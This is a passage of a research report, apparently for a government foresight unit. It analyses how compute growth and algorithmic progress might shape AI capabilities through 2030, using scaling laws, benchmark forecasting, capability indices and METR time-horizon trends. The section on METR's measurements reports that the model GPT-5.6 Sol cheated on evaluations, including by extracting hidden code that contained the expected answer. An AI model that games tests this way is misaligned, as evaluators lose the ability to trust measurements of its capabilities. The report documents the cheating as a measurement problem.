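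If gains grow with scale, a foresight unit should not apply one rate of progress to every compute path. Developers on a high path would benefit more from the same ideas, so a common rate would understate the gap between paths (and slower compute growth might also delay the discovery of new ideas). The unit would also have to state which older method it is using as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. As developers train larger ones, their efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at about twofold.

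Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies by up to 61-fold, depending on the developer's own technology. At 3x a year, a 61-fold difference equals almost four years of progress. The same paper attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to improvements shared across the industry, compared with nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier. A single figure for "frontier" effective compute therefore omits large differences between developers.

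### Effective compute on the three paths

The table shows how many times larger the effective compute of the largest training run would be in 2030 than in 2025. The 2x column is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed and to 1.9x, the low end of the range in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates. The 10x column uses Ho's best guess.

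| Compute path | 2x algorithmic progress | 3x | 6x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2x a year) | 1,000 | 7,800 | 250,000 | 3.2 million |
| Middle (3x a year) | 7,800 | 59,000 | 1.9 million | 24 million |
| High (5x a year) | 100,000 | 760,000 | 24 million | 310 million |

Effective compute grows about 250,000-fold on the low path with 6x progress and about 760,000-fold on the high path with 3x progress. In 2030, a developer on the high path has almost 100 times as much physical compute as one on the low path, but only three times as much effective compute.

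The choice of estimate for algorithmic progress matters nearly as much as the choice of compute path. Moving from the low path to the high path multiplies the result by 98. Moving from 3x to 6x progress multiplies it by 32, and moving from 3x to 10x multiplies it by 412. Better data on chips and power stations would not narrow the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. A foresight unit should therefore vary algorithmic progress separately from compute, with at least two rates for each path. Using one rate in every scenario would make the scenarios look much more precise than they are.

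### Compute after the initial training run

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything that came after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning models changed this. Developers make them by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. The model attempts many problems, such as maths questions with known answers, and the training software adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. The model learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

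Pre-training takes a smaller share of compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of training and each answer uses more inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that new techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

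The saving was unlikely to keep growing for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. In its example, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pre-training after four months and ten times as much after eight. Further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction because there is no public compute figure.

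Inference costs are harder to include in effective compute. The newer of Scher's two Qwen models took far less compute to train but was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which many criminals could afford. Shah replied that the cost of running models does matter for the hardest tasks they can usefully do today.

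Both could be right about different parts of a map. For a single attack, the main question is whether a model can do the task at all. If a company wants a task done a million times at $24 each, the total is $24 million, and the supply of inference compute becomes a limit. A scenario should therefore state both how much compute went into training a model and how long the model may reason on each task.

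### GPT-5 as a test of the index

Training compute can be a misleading measure of capability. GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put GPT-5 second. Yet on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09.

With the average k of 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress does not explain the gap either. OpenAI released the two models six months apart, and six months of progress at 6x a year would be equivalent to only 2.4 times as much compute. Most of the difference probably comes from reasoning, since GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the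 industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, all the improvement from GPT-4o's 1.77 to GPT-5's 2.65 came after pre-training.

The 28-fold figure is rough, because k comes from Llama models that did not reason at length. But GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. An analyst who assumed that the most capable model was also the largest would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of almost 20.

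OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would have been a better guide in this case, since it rose while the final training run shrank. A foresight unit could use R&D compute as a second index, but not to rank individual models, because it covers a developer's whole research programme.

### How capabilities spread

Rising efficiency affects leading developers and their followers differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year. Leading developers benefit from this too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while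 older capabilities spread.

In the running example, the largest training run of 2025 would have cost about $830 million at OpenAI's 2025 prices. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year and algorithms improve 3x a year, matching that model in 2030 would cost about $640,000. If algorithms improve 6x a year instead, it would cost about $20,000. A developer that still spent $830 million in 2030 would have between 1,300 and 42,000 times as much effective compute as in 2025.

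The lower compute estimates may be too optimistic. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. If the gains from new methods depend on scale, a small developer's gains will be below these averages.

Followers can also catch up when leaders reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, a point beyond which more compute barely makes a model more useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with 1,000 times the budget would gain almost nothing on that task. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

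The access effect also weakens legal thresholds. The compute needed to train a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 25 months if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, 15 months at 6x and nine months at Scher's 20x. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer chip.

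Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Open-weight models remove that limit, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, based on open models that can run on a personal computer. In a year, the frontier on the *Rosetta Stone* scale rises by about 0.55, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

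Such a short lag is hard to reconcile with slow catch-up. If a follower had 1% of the leader's training compute and relied only on better algorithms, it would need more than four years to match the leader's current model if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, and about a year and a half if it improved 20x a year. Some open developers work with budgets that small. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the largest run that year.

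A foresight unit could therefore use the frontier rate of progress to estimate when a leading developer will first reach each capability, and the open-weight lag to estimate when that capability will run on personal computers. If a leading developer first reached a capability in early 2028, a lag of up to a year would put it on personal computers by early 2029. The unit would need to measure the lag regularly, because it depends on whether the strongest open developers continue to publish their models.

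## What compute can and cannot predict about capabilities

An estimate of effective compute is only a quantity of arithmetic, and a foresight unit needs to know what models could do with it. A "better" model can mean three things that people often confuse: lower loss, a higher test score or greater usefulness. For a model that helps a bookkeeper, loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text in, for example, an accounting manual. Its test score is the share of exam questions on sales tax that it answers correctly. Its usefulness is how much sooner the bookkeeper files an accurate return with its help. Compute predicts loss well and test scores under some conditions, but it predicts usefulness poorly.

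### What ten times more compute does to loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that researchers later used to measure algorithmic progress. The formula adds two terms to the fixed floor E, one for the loss from having only N parameters and one for the loss from training on only D tokens (words or fragments of words). The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the training data grows, but both shrink more and more slowly.

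Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated it from 240 data points that they recovered from a published chart:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this version to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, and to larger models with the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last column converts loss into the probability the model gives, on geometric average, to the actual next token.

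| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor E | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 | 14.6% |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.817 | 0 | 16.2% |

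Ten times more compute lowers the total loss by only 2.7%, but it removes about a third (34%) of the loss that training can remove. The original coefficients would give 30%, so the mistakes in them have little effect on this estimate. They mattered more for the claimed precision. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

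Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in test scores. Chinchilla used the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but far less training data. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, about half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The comparison also shows that compute alone does not determine loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose because a small model trained on extra data is cheaper to run.

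The formula is almost useless for the three running scenarios. It gives a loss of 1.843 for the largest run of 2030 on the low path and 1.828 on the high path, which is less than 1% apart even though the compute budgets differ by a factor of nearly 100. These estimates also require extrapolating to at least 27,000 times Chinchilla's compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the original formula fits the data behind it well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap between the fitted models and the predicted one widens.

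### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some test scores do not follow loss smoothly, so a small change in loss may not translate into a known change in score. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a foresight unit could get no warning of the abilities it most wants to know about.

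A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps depended heavily on how researchers scored the answers. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 60%. As models improved, a researcher who counted only finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, while one who counted correct steps would see steady improvement.

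Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, added evidence that capabilities improve smoothly. Earlier studies often tested only about five models across a huge range of compute, and a steep curve looks like a jump when it has so few points. With many more models, Ruan and colleagues found smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers.

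Some jumps in capability do not come from how a task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. A finer score would not reveal partial success in a transformer with fewer layers.

The "mirage" argument is less reassuring for a foresight unit than it may seem, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. If a task has ten necessary steps, completing nine of them is still a failure. It helps to measure the steps as well as the finished task, since progress on the steps can give warning, but this works only if someone has already identified the task and broken it down.

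### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Models' scores on even simple exam questions have proved hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the incorrect answer choices. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each score through the steps researchers use to calculate it.

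On a multiple-choice question, a model spreads its probability over everything it might write next, including words that are not among the options. The scorer ignores those words and marks the answer correct if the right option has a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 6% and 7%. It gives the right option three times the probability that the small model did, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

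Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on one set of school science questions, the log-probability models gave the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. To predict the score, a forecaster would therefore also have to predict how much probability models will give each wrong answer.

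Averaging over many questions and tasks removes some of this noise. David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related training compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that the aggregate score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not.

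### What 2025 and 2026 added

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictions. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed no clear trend. The result could also depend on the set-up. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and went up and down in another's, although both trained models on the same text collection.

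Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results at Apple by skipping loss and predicting scores directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments and used this formula, where Q is the share of correct answers after an adjustment for guessing, and A and α are fitted separately for each test:

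−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Researchers fitted a formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve tests, the predictions missed by an average of two percentage points. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model by the same recipe, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and left out scores close to guessing when they fitted the curves. Lourie and colleagues looked at what happens when those conditions vary. An AI company can control these conditions in its own experiments, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a coding test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. A foresight unit cannot control them when it is watching several companies whose recipes are secret and changing.

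The range of a forecast also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) studied tests on which a model writes out its answer. It found that forecasts were useful only when the largest model used to fit them had at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. The table shows how long the largest training run on each path would take to outgrow these two ranges, starting from 2025.

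| Range of the forecast | Low path | Middle path | High path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 times more compute | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 times more compute | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

On the high path, even the longer range runs out before the end of 2028. Past models stop being a guide sooner when compute grows faster, so capabilities are hardest to predict in the scenario where warning matters most.

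In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well the best models can do, rather than how well a typical model will do. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models, many of which different groups fine-tuned from the same base model. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on difficult maths problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

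On four of six tests this boundary barely moved from one quarter to the next, so a curve fitted to older models still worked for newer ones. On maths the boundary kept rising, because developers were getting more out of the same pre-training compute. A unit could use such boundaries for knowledge tests, but it would have to re-estimate the maths boundary often.

Compute contributed less to the accuracy of these forecasts than the small errors suggest. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 98% of the next quarter's models to fall at or below their curve. The actual share differed from that target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. They made these comparisons only at levels of compute that the older models had already covered. The largest run of 2025 used 500 times the compute in their 10^24 example.

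Better statistics may improve predictions of capabilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the idea that average loss hides too much, since a model may be improving on code but not on history. It therefore uses a neural network to predict performance from the losses on individual tokens, and reports predictions 44% better than those of standard S-shaped curves across 66 tasks. But the method needs token losses from a model that is already in training, and outsiders rarely have them.

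### Pooling many tests

Since averages are easier to predict than single tests, several groups have tried to summarise many tests in one or a few numbers. Ruan and colleagues looked for the combinations of standard benchmark scores that best explained the differences between 77 models from 21 families. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

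They then linked compute to capability and capability to the score on a new test:

capability = θ × ln(compute) + ν

score = σ(β × capability + α)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first equation has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues later used. θ and ν are specific to a family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, and β and α are specific to the test. Within a family, the straight line from compute to the main capability score explained over 90% of the variation.

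Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. But these forecasts used a model's scores on some tests to predict its score on another, and nobody has such scores for a model that does not exist yet. To start from a compute budget, a unit would have to guess θ and ν for a future family. When Ruan and colleagues predicted scores from compute alone, the errors were much larger.

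Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best test score at a given time. They predicted the score from training compute or release date, either directly or by first predicting a pooled score like Ruan's or a rating based on which of two chatbot answers users prefer. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean square) on later models in a set of 38.

| Route to the test score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
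|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through user ratings | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through a pooled test score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The two most accurate methods used release dates and ignored compute. This makes sense because a release date reflects both growing budgets and improving algorithms, while a compute figure reflects only the budgets. But a date-based method assumes that both trends continue, so it would produce the same forecast for 2030 on the low compute path as on the high one. A unit that wants to compare compute scenarios has to use the less accurate compute-based forecasts or add algorithmic progress to them separately. The errors are only a rough guide, because some of the test periods lasted just two months and included few frontier models.

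The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale and now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks because enough other models have been tested on overlapping sets. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and the index can still place a newer model tested only on the second. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

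The best score on the index has continued to rise steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. A curve of this kind has the form:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

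For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a steepness s of 0.2, a model at 160 would score 12%, a model at 170 would score 50% and a model at 180 would score 88%. At 14 points a year, the best model would go from 160 to 180, and so from 12% to 88%, in about 17 months.

The index is also better than loss for comparing the three paths. In 2030, the high path has 98 times as much physical compute as the low path. At the average rate for Llama models, that lead adds 0.168 × ln(98), or 0.77, on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. If developers on both paths had equally good methods, the low path would therefore be about 17 months of recent progress behind. Using the rate for each of the three Llama generations instead of the average gives a range of about 10 to 21 months.

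Two sources give reasons not to read the index too literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index is not tied to anything measurable outside the tests, whereas a time horizon is tied to human working time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on an effective altruism forum, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. The post also argues that the index's faster growth since 2024 could come from the choice of tests, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. An index is therefore safer for ranking models and paths than for judging whether progress has doubled.

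### Saturated tests and surrounding software

A forecast that AI models will score 95% on a benchmark in 2028 could be correct and still give policymakers almost no useful information, because benchmarks become less informative over time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models all score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that test questions leak into training data and that developers tune their models to popular tests.

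ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments that people can all solve, went through most of this cycle within six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context. Every model scored close to zero in March, so there was no trend to which a forecaster could have fitted a curve.

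The two September scores are even harder to reconcile with a forecast from training compute, because they differ by 37 points even though they belong to the same model, trained with the same compute. Pimpale and colleagues found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% with their simple set of tools and 62% with the best publicly known set. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, of 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best. They expected agents with simple tools to reach 90% almost two years after those with the best.

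For every predicted score, a foresight unit should state how long the model can reason, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. The best available set-up is usually the relevant one for assessing risk, because a determined user will look for it. But tools keep improving after a model's release, so a score predicted for the release date will tend to be too low later.

### Abilities that no test measures

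All of these studies predict test scores, which don't directly measure how useful a model is. The exam question on sales tax includes every fact the bookkeeper's model needs to answer it. A real return might involve two missing receipts, a supplier who has not replied and an unnoticed error in last year's figures. A model could gain 20 points on the exam and still save the bookkeeper no time if she has to check everything it does, or gain only two points and become reliable enough for her to stop checking.

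Forecasters need more data from tests that resemble real work, but they have less because those tests are expensive to run. For example, Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight frontier models on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks from AI development. Their best guess was that agents would match the human experts on the benchmark around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

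Many abilities that matter to governments have no test. The benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index cover coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these would directly show whether a model could keep up a false identity for six months, or calm a hospital's staff during a power cut. A high index makes such abilities more likely, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But the general factor in Ruan's data leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained even among ordinary benchmarks, and there is no reason to think an untested skill would follow it more closely.

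### What a compute scenario can support

A unit can reasonably predict the average over many tests for models with up to perhaps ten times today's compute, if it states its assumptions about algorithms and tools. On the middle path, for example, the largest run of 2027 uses nine times the compute of the largest run of 2025. At the average rate above, the extra compute alone is equivalent to about eight months of recent progress on the pooled scale. The unit could add its estimate of algorithmic progress and use Epoch AI's curves to convert the total into a range of scores on tests that are still hard today. That range could be checked against actual scores within two years.

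A training budget of 10^28 FLOP is not enough to predict whether a model will be able to do a particular job, such as running a payroll department. Loss at that budget is a poor guide to performance on the job, performance on individual tasks follows no common trend, and access to tools can change scores by tens of points. A mapping project can assess a particular skill by having someone break the job into steps, test current models on each step and repeat the tests with every major release. The compute scenario helps decide how often to repeat them. On the high path, models outgrow a 6.7-fold forecasting range in 14 months, so an annual test would leave very little margin.

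## How slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures what they can do by the length of the tasks they complete. Length means how long a skilled person would need, and the AI usually works several times faster. METR's best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. Officials can picture a day's or a month's work more easily than 160 points on an index. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a forecasting model that converts a path of compute growth into a path of time horizons, which is almost exactly what a foresight unit needs.

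### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

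probability of success = 1/(1 + (task length/horizon)^k)

When a task is as long as the horizon, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The constant k measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, crosses 50% at about 12 hours and 80% at about 70 minutes, so k is about 0.6. The same curve would give the model a 17% chance of completing a task that takes 167 hours, or one working month, but METR's tasks were too short to test that.

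A horizon averages over very uneven results. METR found that, of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time.

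### The series and its doubling times

The first four horizons below come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
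| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

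The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

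METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Cheating by models makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

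METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore a safer starting point for calculations than the lower bound for its successor.

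### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues begin with two assumptions. The first is that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency gain from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second assumption, which they take from the economics of innovation, is about how algorithms improve:

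dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The equation omits researchers, on the assumption that compute, rather than staff, limits progress.

To see what happens over time, divide both sides of the second equation by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles where the two terms rise together:

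growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The authors estimate that algorithms get close to this rate within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. If a developer's training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

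From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so the paper infers that γ is constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, quadrupling compute each year would double the horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed. Training with ten times as much compute but the same methods would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

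The second assumption greatly affects the three compute scenarios. If algorithmic progress varied separately from compute, a scenario could combine slow compute growth with fast algorithmic progress. That combination isn't possible under this model, because developers on the low path would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. Algorithmic progress would be about 1.9x a year on the low path and 4.6x on the high path. If R&D compute grew at the same rates as compute for the largest run, effective compute would grow about 860-fold by 2030 on the low path and 6.5 million-fold on the high path.

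### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models of different sizes built with the same methods should lie on a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute, and models built with other methods should lie on a parallel line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the horizons for the other data points from ordinary benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

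The analysis used 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark could have its own starting level, but all of them had to share one slope, which explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size. The study therefore used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, given the best balance of size and data. Using this figure in place of actual compute raised R² to 0.949.

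The fit is good, but the evidence is limited, as the authors acknowledge. It comes from two model families, neither of which reasons at length before answering, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. It also tests only the link from training compute to the time horizon, and many other models of AI progress would predict the same straight lines. The large predicted effect of a slowdown depends on the claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which remains an assumption.

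### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI. They reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 and extended the series to 2030 using the company's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute would roughly follow its past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly.

If compute growth slows, AI would be able to do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones would be delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. A slowdown in 2028 would not delay a milestone that a developer was going to reach in 2027.

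In an alternative version of the paper's forecast, extra compute gradually becomes less useful, as the flattening in the paper's data might suggest. This raises the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven. If returns are diminishing, the main forecast understates the delay a slowdown would cause.

A foresight unit can do a simpler version of this calculation for the three running paths. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes log2(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. If compute grew fivefold a year in the past and now grows g-fold, then:

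months needed = 3.8 × past doubling time × ln(5)/ln(g)

The dates in the table count from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

| Compute path | If the horizon doubled every 7 months | If it doubled every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| High (5x a year) | 27 months (May 2028) | 15 months (May 2027) |
| Middle (3x a year) | 39 months (May 2029) | 22 months (December 2027) |
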